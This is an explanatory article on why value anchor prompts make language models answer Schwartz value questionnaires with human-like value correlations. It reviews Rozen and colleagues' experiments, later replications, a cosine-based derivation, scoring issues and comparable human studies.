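# Why naming a value makes language models answer value questionnaires as people do

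## What a value anchor prompt does

A value anchor prompt instructs a language model to answer a questionnaire as a person committed to one named value, such as obeying rules or protecting nature. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure what people hold important, and in the early 2020s researchers began giving the same questionnaires to language models. Most of these studies examined which values a model ranks high or low. The value anchor prompt came from research into whether the answers a model gives in one session relate to each other the way one person's answers do.

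Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) introduced the prompt in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* and found that models show consistent values when given it. A model that answers as someone devoted to one value also scores higher on values the prompt doesn't mention if they usually go with the named value in people, and lower on those that usually conflict with it. Over many sessions, each with a different named value, the answers begin to look like data from a human population.

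### Schwartz's values and the questionnaire

The human pattern comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise the same small set of basic values. He defines a value as a broad goal, such as safety or independence, that guides judgement and behaviour across many situations. The original theory had ten values. A refined version from 2012 splits them into 19, which fall into four groups. The table follows the grouping in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a Polish study that used the refined theory.

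| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction of thought (forming one's own ideas), self-direction of action (acting freely), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success), power-dominance (authority over people), power-resources (money and possessions), face (public image) |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others), humility |
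| Self-transcendence | benevolence-dependability (being a reliable friend), benevolence-caring (looking after those close by), universalism-concern (justice for the weak), universalism-nature, universalism-tolerance |

Schwartz's stronger claim is that the values form a circle, the value circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The four groups go around it in the order of the table, so openness to change is opposite conservation and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Someone who prizes independence will probably also enjoy novelty, since both involve trying things out. The same person will probably care less about conformity, because it is hard to explore and do what is expected at the same time.

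Schwartz and his colleagues built the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR, to measure the 19 values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) collects authorised translations of it and of three older instruments. The PVQ-RR has 57 items, three for each value, and each item describes what matters to an imaginary person. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives this sample item for universalism-nature: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how much they resemble the person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* explains that researchers infer what respondents value from the people they call similar to themselves, so nobody has to rate a value in the abstract.

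Some people give fives and sixes to nearly everything, and others rarely go above four, so researchers centre the raw scores. They take the average of a value's three items and subtract the respondent's average over all items. The centred score shows how important the value is relative to that person's other values. For example, a centred score of 0.8 for benevolence-caring means that the respondent rates it 0.8 points above their own average. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends the same correction for a shorter 21-item version of the scale.

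Such data give two kinds of result, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing them. The value ranking is the order of the values by average importance across all respondents. In most societies, people put caring for those close to them near the top and dominance over others near the bottom. The value correlations describe how the scores of two values vary together across respondents. A population could rank benevolence first and power last without any correlation between them, for instance if everybody gave the same answers. The circle is a claim about correlations, and it requires some of them to be negative. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) stresses how much of Schwartz's theory depends on negative correlations between opposing values.

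Rozen and colleagues took their human benchmark from a 2022 study by Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch, in which the circle appears in the order the theory predicts. The study had 53,472 participants in 49 cultural groups. Their mean age was 34, and 59% were women. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also reports the 19 values and the four groups, among 9,590 people who answered a Chinese translation of the questionnaire.

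### Language models in outline

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, books and computer code. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way and so may well respond to a questionnaire by writing more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses instructions, example dialogues and judgements about which of two replies people prefer. After this stage, the model will usually fill in the questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues tested post-trained Llama models, and their experiment doesn't show which stage of training produces the human-like pattern.

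Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and the numbers computed along the way activations. From the final vector, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. To find the direction for benevolence, for example, a researcher can average the activations over texts that express it and subtract the average over texts that do not. The result is a vector v, and how far a new activation h extends along v indicates how strongly the text expresses benevolence. The researcher can also steer the model by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and see whether the output becomes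 more benevolent. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses directions for each of Schwartz's ten original values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Unlike steering, a value anchor prompt changes the activations only in the way any other text would.

### The original experiment

Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to six models: GPT-4-0314 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, Llama 3.1 from Meta in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), and Google's open Gemma 2 in two sizes (9 and 27 billion). They put all 57 items in a single prompt. The basic instruction closely followed the one people receive. It asked the model to rate "how much the person described is like you" from 1 to 6, and added that it should answer "without elaborating on your reasoning", so that it returned only numbers.

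The value anchor prompt adds one sentence that begins "Answer as a person that is" and ends with a phrase for the anchored value. The phrases come from a different questionnaire, the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, which Julie Lee and colleagues published in 2019. For conformity to rules, the phrase is "obeying all rules and laws"; for universalism-nature, it is "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Because the anchors come from a separate questionnaire, no prompt repeats a PVQ-RR item word for word, although the last example is close in meaning to one.

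The appendix lists a twentieth phrase, on animal welfare, which matches none of the 19 values in the questionnaire. It also seems to have swapped the phrases for the two power values, since it lists the one about money and possessions under power-dominance and the one about authority over others under power-resources. Neither problem affects the main result much, because the correlations pool all sessions regardless of the anchor's label, and the two power values are next to each other on the circle.

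The experiment compared the value anchor prompt with four others. The basic prompt contained only the instruction. The names prompt asked the model to answer as someone such as Ms. Garcia or Mr. Kim, using 300 combinations of titles and surnames spread evenly over five ethnic groups. The demographic prompt gave the model a randomly chosen age, gender, occupation and hobby. For the generated persona prompt, the model first wrote a two- or three-sentence character sketch and then answered as that character. One of Gemini's sketches described Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who is devoted to her job and enjoys the company of family and friends.

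Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times under each prompt at each of two temperatures, 0.0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At 0.7 the model's choices vary. At 0.0 it always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs of one prompt give nearly identical sessions, and differences between sessions have to come from differences between prompts. The names prompt has 300 versions, but the basic prompt varies only in whether it uses the male or female form of the questionnaire. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) report using each form in half of the runs.

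To compare value rankings, the analysis averaged the centred scores over all sessions, ranked the 19 values by their averages and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

Nineteen values give a 19 × 19 table of correlations, which is hard to take in at a glance. Multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map, much as one could map a country from a table of distances between its towns. The method treats strongly positively correlated values as close together and negatively correlated values as far apart, then looks for the arrangement of 19 points on a flat sheet that best fits all the pairs. In maps made from human answers, the values form a rough circle.

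A map of this kind has no fixed orientation, so two maps with the same shape can look different because one is rotated. Procrustes fitting corrects for this by moving the model's map over the human one until the matching points are as close as possible. The remaining distances are the real disagreement. If hᵢ is the position of value i on the human map and mᵢ is its position on the fitted model map, the score is the sum of ‖hᵢ − mᵢ‖² over the 19 values, with zero being a perfect match.

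### How close the answers come to human ones

With the value anchor prompt, models rank values in roughly the same order as people, with Spearman correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, but many combinations of model and prompt exceed 0.8 without naming any value. The clear failure is GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which ranked conformity to rules first (people rank it 16th) and benevolence-caring 18th (people rank it first). With the anchor at temperature 0.0, GPT-4 ranked benevolence-caring third and, like people, put power-dominance last. It still ranked universalism-nature fourth, while people rank it twelfth.

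Some disagreement is expected because the human ranking depends on who answers. The 53,472 participants were not a representative sample. When Rozen and colleagues compared the participants' ranking with representative samples from the European Social Survey, the correlation was 0.79, within the range that the anchored models reached.

The prompts differ in the value correlations they produce. The table gives the squared difference between each model's map and the human map, at temperature 0.0 and then at 0.7, so lower numbers are better.

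| Model | Value anchor | Generated persona | Names | Demographic | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.44 |
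| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 | none / 0.15 | none / 0.64 |

The contrast is sharpest for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which at temperature 0.0 scores 0.11 with the anchor, 0.71 with names and 0.87 with the basic prompt. Its map is close to the human circle with the anchor and much further off with names. Both Llama models also do much better with the anchor. Rozen and colleagues attribute the effect to values scoring lower the further they are from the anchored one on the circle.

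However, the comparison with the basic prompt overstates the anchor's advantage, because a correlation needs variation and a model given the basic prompt answers almost the same way every time. The basic-prompt cell for Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0.0 is empty because some values did not vary at all. The other cell is empty because the model's answers to the demographic prompt were not in a usable form. A high score in the last column is therefore due more to missing variation than to the model misrepresenting how values relate. Names, demographics and generated personas are fairer comparisons because each produces a varied set of respondents.

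The anchor's lead over those three is sometimes small or absent. GPT-4 at temperature 0.7 scores 0.22 with both anchors and generated personas, and at 0.0 the gap is only 0.02. Gemma 2 9B at 0.7 scores 0.11 with anchors and 0.12 with titles and surnames alone. Gemma 2 27B does slightly better with demographics (0.15) than with anchors (0.17). The anchor has the best score in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature, ties in one and loses in one. The paper's statement that it "consistently" gives a significantly lower difference slightly overstates the results in its table. The table has no error bars, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence either way.

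The anchor is reliable. Its scores stay between 0.10 and 0.23 for every model and never move by more than 0.02 when the temperature changes. With the demographic prompt, Gemini's score goes from 0.42 to 0.75 on the same change. Some of this steadiness is to be expected, because a set of anchors that covers all 19 values varies exactly what the questionnaire measures, whereas surnames and hobbies affect values only indirectly, if at all.

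The layout of the questionnaire matters less. Rozen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two Llama models with the items presented one after another. Llama 3.1 8B again scored 0.18 with the anchor, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14, up from 0.10. With generated personas, the larger model improved from about 0.4 to 0.20, which again narrows the anchor's lead.

### Newer models

The six models came out in 2023 and 2024, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest follow-up on newer models is *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), which is not an independent replication because Naama Rozen co-wrote both papers. It tested seven open models and no closed commercial ones. The three from 2025 were OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two sizes (20 and 120 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The other four were Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama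 3.

Unlike the original, this set-up uses the ten values of the older theory and their 40-item questionnaire. Its prompts are also more detailed. One begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and explains power as status, prestige and control over people and resources. Each prompt ran 100 times at temperature 0.7. The analysis again used multidimensional scaling and Procrustes fitting, but the score is similarity, which is one minus the leftover difference, multiplied by 100 in the results, so higher is better.

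When each of the ten values had the same number of sessions, similarity to the human map ranged from 73.6 for GPT-OSS-20B to 84.4 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.7 and Qwen3-235B scored 80.8. All seven maps were roughly circular. If the two papers scale differences in the same way, the original experiment's anchor scores would convert to between 77 and 90, although maps of ten and nineteen points are not strictly comparable. The pattern still appears in models from 2025, but it is no stronger in newer or larger models, and the two OpenAI models fit worst.

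Yehudai and colleagues also pointed out that the original design simulates a population in which each person is devoted to a single value, which is not much like a real population. They cite an earlier estimate that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. To represent that 53%, they let the model answer without a value prompt, and they weighted the ten prompted groups by how common each dominant value is among people. Average similarity rose from 79.4 to 82.8, a modest gain that appeared in all seven models.

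In a separate test in the same paper, the models answered yes or no to statements about politics, ethics, personality and everyday interests. With the full descriptions, answers under opposing groups of values correlated negatively, as the circle predicts. The pattern was less consistent when the prompts gave only the name of the value. The anchors in the original experiment, at four to fourteen words each, fall between these two kinds of prompt in length.

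The other result is about whether the prompted models also reproduce the known links between people's values and their personality traits, everyday habits and giving to charity. The models' table of correlations matched the human one at an average correlation of 0.73 for everyday behaviours and 0.78 for a game in which the player keeps money or gives it away. For a scale of helpfulness the average was only 0.39, and Llama 3 8B came out slightly below zero. The effect therefore extends unevenly to questions about conduct, though all of these answers are still ratings and choices on a form.

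More recent models also tend to vary less than people do in their answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space of values as those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models formed a narrow cluster at the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across their answers than the least varied national group of people. The study did not use value anchor prompts, but it suggests that the lack of variation under the basic prompt was not limited to 2023 models, and that anyone who wants a population of respondents from a current model still has to create the differences through the prompt.

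### From questionnaires to free text

Most people chat with language models and never give them a value questionnaire with 57 portraits to rate. If a value anchor prompt makes a model behave like a certain kind of person, the effect should also show in what the model writes in conversation.

In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues, first with a neutral instruction and then with an instruction to write a short response in line with a named value. They tested each of Schwartz's ten original values. A separate program trained to detect values in text evaluated the replies. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a reply adds or keeps the named value, and lower when it loses the value or never shows it. Naming the value raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction gained most (0.39 to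 0.85) and conformity least (0.44 to 0.54).

The experiment shows that the model's output expresses the value named in the prompt. It does not test the more interesting question of how the prompt affects neighbouring and opposite values on the circle, because each prompt is scored only on the named value. The model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, is also old and small, and the detector reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of only 0.66 in a validation test.

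The rest of the pattern may not carry over. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) concludes that the values a model reports on questionnaires often differ from those it shows in open-ended exchanges. The most detailed evidence comes from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Earlier work with 681 human raters had established which replies appeal to people with which values. Song and colleagues measured the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each reply, then used those probabilities to rank the model's values.

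The rankings from replies correlated only weakly with the rankings from questionnaires. The average Spearman correlation between two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire was 0.74, but between the replies and the questionnaires it was only about 0.3. The study also prompted seven of the models to answer as members of a demographic group, such as young, old, left-wing or right-wing people, and compared the resulting shifts with real differences between such groups in Europe. It measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shifts point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 on the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 on the replies.

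The method scores replies that somebody else wrote, not ones the model generates, so a model may assign a reply a low probability because of its style, whatever values it expresses. Song and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing the five candidate replies with ten that the model itself had produced. The best candidate typically ranked fourth of the fifteen, so the candidates were not entirely unlike the models' own replies. Human questionnaire scores also predicted which replies people would identify with, so the replies do carry information about values. A larger limitation here is that the study used demographic prompts. "Answer as an old person" leaves the model to infer the values, while a value anchor prompt states one outright, so an anchor might carry over where a demographic label fails.

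A direct test would give a model a value anchor prompt, let it write freely, and score every value in the text. The scores could then be compared with those in *Value Faces* (2026), which rated the values people displayed across their own conversations. Those ratings followed the circle, as adjacent values correlated at 0.26 on average and opposing values at −0.17, with a steady decline in between. These correlations are weak, so a model whose writing matched them would show a much weaker circular pattern than anchored questionnaires produce.

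## The pattern an explanation has to account for

To find out why the anchor produces human-like correlations, Rozen and colleagues examined how the other values' scores depended on their distance from the anchored value. They arranged the 19 values in the order of the value circle and numbered them from the anchor, so that the value in the prompt was at position 0, the next value at position 1, and so on. Then they averaged the scores at each position over all 19 anchors.

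In the resulting fall-off curve, the anchored value scores highest and its neighbours almost as high. Scores then decline towards the far side of the circle and climb again on the way back. The curve is roughly a cosine wave for five of the six models, the exception being Gemma 2 9B.

Because the curve averages over all 19 anchors, its shape comes from the anchors rather than from the models' general preferences among values. Models give kindness a high score under almost any prompt, so a high score for kindness next to one anchor would be weak evidence that the anchor raised it. But across the 19 anchors every value takes every position exactly once, so these general preferences add the same amount at each position.

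### From the curve to the correlations

A simple formula shows that such a curve is enough to produce human-like correlations. Give each value i an angle θᵢ on the circle. In a session whose prompt names value a, let the score of value i be

mᵢ + A cos(θᵢ − θₐ) + noise

Here mᵢ is the value's score in the default profile, the average score the model gives it regardless of the anchor. A is the strength of the anchor. The cosine is 1 for the anchored value, 0 for a value a quarter of the way round the circle and −1 for the opposite value, so the anchor raises the first score by A, doesn't change the second and lowers the third by A. The noise has variance s². Part of the noise is chance, since Zhang and colleagues found that models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The rest is every other way the real scores differ from a perfect wave, so s² can be above zero even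 at temperature 0.0.

The correlation of two values i and j depends on how they deviate from their own averages in the same sessions. The default scores mᵢ and mⱼ are the same in every session and drop out. That leaves the average, over all anchors, of A cos(θᵢ − θₐ) times A cos(θⱼ − θₐ). A school identity turns a product of cosines into a sum:

cos x cos y = ½ cos(x − y) + ½ cos(x + y)

The difference x − y is the angle d between the two values, whatever the anchor. The sum x + y changes with the anchor, and if the anchors are spread evenly round the circle its cosine averages to zero. The covariance is therefore (A²/2) cos d. Each value's variance is A²/2 + s², so the correlation is

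r(d) = (A²/2) cos d / (A²/2 + s²)

An invented example has 19 evenly spaced values, A = 1.5 and s² = 0.5. Then A²/2 is 1.125, and r(d) is 0.69 times cos d. Neighbouring values are 360/19, or about 19, degrees apart and correlate at 0.65. The most distant pairs are nine steps, or 171 degrees, apart and correlate at −0.68. Multidimensional scaling maps a correlation matrix of this kind as a ring, with the values in the right order.

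The wave could be a plateau instead of a cosine, with each anchor raising the named value and the two values on each side of it by 2 points and leaving the other fourteen unchanged. The table compares the two shapes, with the same noise in both.

| Steps apart | Cosine: change in score | Cosine: correlation | Plateau: change in score | Plateau: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.50 | 1.00 | +2 | 1.00 |
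| 1 | +1.42 | 0.65 | +2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | +0.82 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 7 | −1.02 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 9 | −1.48 | −0.68 | 0 | −0.22 |

The plateau also produces a circular map. Distant values correlate negatively because they rise in different sessions, even though no anchor lowers any score. If an anchor raised only the named value, every pair of values would have the same slightly negative correlation, and the map would not be circular. The circular map therefore depends on the anchor's effect spreading to neighbouring values, and is weak evidence that the model treats opposite values as conflicting. The evidence for conflict is that scores keep declining in the far half of the fall-off curve.

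The map is also a poor guide to how strong the effect is. With s² = 4 in place of 0.5, the cosine example would give 0.21 for neighbours and −0.22 for the most distant pairs, but the ring would have the same shape. Rozen and colleagues report that the anchored and human structures correlate at 0.87 to 0.95. These correlations compare how the values are arranged, so they don't show whether a model playing a person who loves nature exaggerates how much such people dislike power.

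The derivation needs anchors all the way round the circle. The experimenters supplied them by using one phrase for every value in Schwartz's theory, which guarantees that both dimensions of the circle vary. If they had used only two roughly opposite anchors, obeying rules and having original ideas, values near either end of that axis would have correlated strongly, values at right angles to it would hardly have moved, and the map would have collapsed towards a line. The experimenters did not set how each phrase affected the other eighteen values.

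The values are spaced more evenly in the example than in reality. Six of the 19 anchors belong to conservation and only four to openness to change. Human values are also unevenly spaced. *Basic human values* (Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, 2007) gives an angle of 8 degrees between family security and politeness but 54.5 degrees between creativity and daring, although the values in each pair belong to adjacent types in the ten-value theory. Uneven spacing changes the numbers and stretches the ring a little, but it doesn't alter the argument.

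### Where the ranking comes from

The value ranking has a different source. The cosine term averages to zero over evenly spread anchors, leaving only mᵢ, so the ranking is the default profile. This explains why prompts that name no value reproduce the human ranking about as well as prompts that do. For Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0.0, benevolence-caring has a centred score of 0.80 with anchors and 0.87 with surnames, and self-direction of action scores 0.76 and 0.84. Explaining the default profile would not explain the effect of the anchor, or vice versa.

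The default profile resembles the human one but differs on some values. Across the six models at temperature 0.0, universalism-tolerance scores between 0.90 and 1.93 with anchors, against 0.37 among people. It ranks first in four models and third in the other two, but sixth among people. Hedonism scores 0.23 among people and between −0.61 and 0.04 in the models. Power-dominance ranks last or second to last in every model, and scores further below average than it does among people. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes a similar profile across many studies, with models favouring universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement.

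The formula breaks down for power-dominance, whose average score is lower with surnames than with anchors in all six models (−2.82 against −2.14 for GPT-4, for example). If anchors only added a wave to a fixed profile, the two averages should be about equal. The likely cause is the six-point scale. A value that already gets ones and twos can rise a long way when a prompt names it or its neighbours, but it can't fall much when a prompt names its opposite, so its average with anchors ends up higher.

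The default profile can also change with the sampling temperature. With surnames, Gemini 1.0 Pro ranks benevolence-caring third at temperature 0.0, with a score of 1.56, but thirteenth at 0.7, with a score of −0.10.

### Gemma 2 9B

Gemma 2 9B lacks the wave, but at temperature 0.0 its map differs from the human one by only 0.10, which matches the best of the other models. Rozen and colleagues don't explain this result, which would be puzzling if the fall-off curve were the only way to produce human-like correlations.

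It could have a curve of another shape, since the plateau above also produces a ring. Averaging may also hide the wave. The published curve averages 19 anchors. If some anchors shift the scores strongly and others barely, or if the model's order of values differs locally from Schwartz's, the average can look irregular even though the correlations, which use every session separately, are orderly. Plotting one curve per anchor would distinguish these cases.

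Gemma 2 9B also comes close to the human map when the prompt gives a surname or a demographic description instead of naming a value, so the explanation may need to be more general. The formula can accommodate this if the score of value i is written as mᵢ + u cos θᵢ + v sin θᵢ + noise, where u and v vary from session to session. Here u can be read as a leaning towards openness over conservation, and v as a leaning towards concern for others over self-interest. If u and v are independent and have equal variance, the correlations again follow cos d. A value anchor prompt sets u and v to A cos θₐ and A sin θₐ. A surname might shift them slightly as a side effect, which is enough because the size of the shifts does not affect the correlations.

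On this reading, which is a guess, Gemma 2 9B already relates the values to one another along two dimensions, and any prompt that moves it along both will make the circle appear in its answers. The other models may do the same but respond too little or too erratically to surnames for the circle to appear. An explanation that works only when the prompt contains a value word would not cover the results with surnames and demographics, at least for the Gemma models.

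### Raw and centred scores

Whether the anchor pushes opposite values down depends on how one scores the answers. Centred scores are relative to the session's average, so they always add up to zero, and some can rise only if others fall.

Suppose a model gives all 19 values a raw score of 4. When a prompt names universalism-nature, the model raises that value and four related ones to 6 but still rates power at 4. The average over all values rises to 4.53, so power's centred score falls from 0 to −0.53. Someone who saw only the centred scores would conclude that a person who loves nature cares less about power, even though the model's answer about power had not changed.

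Rozen and colleagues describe centring for the rankings but don't mention it for the correlations or the fall-off curve. Centring doesn't change the curve's shape, because averaged over all the anchors it subtracts the same amount at every position. So in five of the models, opposite values score lower than unrelated ones whether or not the scores were centred. But the curve can't show whether opposite values score lower than they would have without an anchor.

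Only raw scores can show that, and only when compared with raw scores from the same model with no value in the prompt. The basic prompt produces an odd ranking in GPT-4, so an average over surnames or demographic descriptions would be a safer baseline. However, if some prompts lead the model to give higher ratings to everything, the raw correlation between every pair of values rises for reasons unrelated to values. In the cosine example, a general shift with a variance of 0.5 would change the correlation of the most distant pair from −0.68 to −0.29. It therefore makes sense to report both kinds of score.

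### What happens when people's values shift

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to change one value in people and see what happened to the others. The closest human counterpart to the value anchor prompt is the first experiment in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009). Students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values, then saw an invented ranking that they believed was the average for their fellow students. It put the four values of one group (self-transcendence, for example) in the top four places. It gave the opposing group and the two unrelated groups about the same middling position, so it didn't single out the opposing values as unimportant. The students read a short description of people who hold the promoted values and explained the ranking in their own words. Finally, they ranked 16 different values, four from each group. A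 control group did a memory task instead.

The table shows how many ranks each group of values moved for the 166 students who remained after the researchers excluded nine who had become suspicious.

| Promoted group | Change in that group | Change in the opposing group | Changes in the two unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13, +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | +2.33 | −2.49 | +0.12, −0.31 |
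| Openness to change | +2.40 | −1.76 | −0.30, −0.49 |
| Conservation | +2.74 | −2.17 | +0.21, −0.59 |

None of the changes in the unrelated groups differed significantly from the control group's, while all the others did. The changes very nearly follow a cosine curve, with the promoted group rising by about two and a half ranks, the groups at right angles to it staying flat, and the group opposite it falling by about as much as the promoted group rose.

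A ranking has the same constraint as centring, because one value can only move up if another moves down. But the constraint doesn't determine which values move down. If the experiment had only raised the promoted group by 2.34 ranks, the other three groups should have dropped by about 0.8 each. Instead, nearly all of the drop was in the opposing group. A ranking can't rule out that the opposing values kept their absolute importance while the unrelated ones rose half as far as the promoted ones. But nothing in the procedure gave students a reason to care more about the unrelated values, so real opposition is the more natural reading.

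Maio and colleagues also tested behaviour, with less clear results. Students saw value words in a puzzle or memory task and then did a seemingly unrelated task. After words about security, students with a leaky pen reached for a clean one or for the wipes sooner than students who had seen words about self-direction. In a quiz, self-direction words made students curious about 46% of the answers they didn't know, and security words about 24%. The control groups fell in between both times, but neither kind of prime differed significantly from control, and each experiment had only about 60 participants. In the final experiment, words about achievement improved performance on puzzles and made students less willing to help the experimenter, and words about benevolence did the opposite. The pattern fits the circle, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in the rankings.

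The students were still answering as themselves, and their values moved a few ranks, whereas a value anchor prompt asks for another person's answers altogether.

### Which human pattern the models match

The human benchmark compares people with each other, and the pattern within one person may differ. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) gives an example. People who often take part in religious practices tend to value tradition more than others do, but they don't place more value on caring for those close to them. Yet when a person is praying, caring matters more to them than at other times, perhaps because they are praying for their family.

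Skimina also separates value traits, a person's lasting priorities, from value states, the goals that matter in what they are doing at the moment. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues measured states by prompting 374 people on their phones seven times a day for a week, which produced reports on 13,873 actions. The states formed the circle when people were doing something by choice, but their ranking differed substantially from that of the traits. So in people, too, the pattern of correlations between values can stay the same while their ranking changes.

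Combining the two distinctions gives four structures, and *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) compares all of them. At three points several weeks apart, participants (up to 449 in a sample) filled in the PVQ-RR and reported their value states for a week. All four structures fitted the circle to some degree but deviated from it in places.

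The anchor experiment treats each session as one respondent and compares the result with people who each answered once, so formally it is about differences between people. But all the sessions come from one model with fixed parameters, and only the prompt changes, so one could equally regard them as a single respondent in 19 different states. Every human structure is roughly circular, so a circular map is consistent with both readings. Comparing the models' answers with the places where each human structure departs from the circle might distinguish them, but nobody appears to have done this.

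The human counterpart of the fall-off curve is a single person's profile of value ratings. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (2017) examined such profiles in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. It used unfolding, which places people and values on the same map so that each person is nearest to the values they rate most highly. The values formed a circle in every sample, and most individuals fitted the map well. A typical person's ratings therefore also decline with distance from that person's position on the map. Comparing how steeply ratings decline in people and in anchored sessions would be a better test of realism than comparing the maps.

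All of these benchmarks rest on ratings, which people may adjust to seem consistent. Pakizeh and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring how quickly people responded. In their first experiment, 44 students rated the importance of one value and then immediately rated a second. They rated the second value faster when it was compatible with or opposed to the first than when the two were unrelated. The effect remained in a third experiment, with 48 students, after the researchers controlled for how related in meaning the students thought the two values were. Opposing values thus seem to be closely linked in memory, as compatible values are. But a link alone doesn't explain why a respondent would rate the second value high rather than low. An explanation of the models' answers that relies on associations between values has the same gap, because text similarity can also be high for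 opposites.

Pakizeh and colleagues also described how a respondent could produce the circle while drawing very little on their own motivations. The respondent rates the first value or two by their real priorities, then rates the rest by what the words mean, giving similar scores to near-synonyms and different scores to near-opposites. The response times suggest that people do more than this. A language model given a value anchor prompt might produce the circle without doing more, since the prompt supplies the first value and the questionnaire supplies the words.

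## Shared wording and consistent answering

The simplest explanation for the anchor's effect is that the model matches words in the prompt and then keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose the prompt describes a person who is "obeying all rules and laws". One of the 57 items reads "It is important to her to obey all the laws", and the model gives it a 6 because the item nearly repeats the prompt. The model writes its 57 numbers one after another, and each number becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Low scores on the other items about rules would contradict that 6, so the model gives them high scores too. Under this explanation, the model needs no information about how values relate to each other in people.

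This explanation only has to account for an anchor raising the named value and its closest neighbours, since that was enough to produce a circular map in the plateau example above. Descriptions of neighbouring values often share words. The anchor for self-direction of action is "being free to act independently", and one item for self-direction of thought is "It is important to her to form her views independently". The anchor for societal security mentions a "safe and stable society", and an item for personal security is about being "personally safe and secure".

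### How closely the anchors match the items

The wording of Rozen and colleagues' prompts is closer to the questionnaire's than their description suggests. They write that the prompts concern the same values as the questionnaire but "do not refer directly to the value items". *AI and My Values* (2026), a study that gave the PVQ-RR to people, prints items from the female version, all of which begin "It is important to her". The table lists some of these items beside the anchors for the same values.

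| Value | Anchor | Rest of the item |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | developing your own original ideas and opinions | to develop her own opinions |
| Hedonism | taking advantage of every opportunity to enjoy life's pleasures | to enjoy life's pleasures |
| Achievement | being ambitious and successful | to be very successful |
| Face | protecting your public image and avoiding being shamed | to protect her public image |
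| Personal security | living and acting in ways that ensure that you are personally safe and secure | to be personally safe and secure |
| Conformity to rules | obeying all rules and laws | to obey all the laws |
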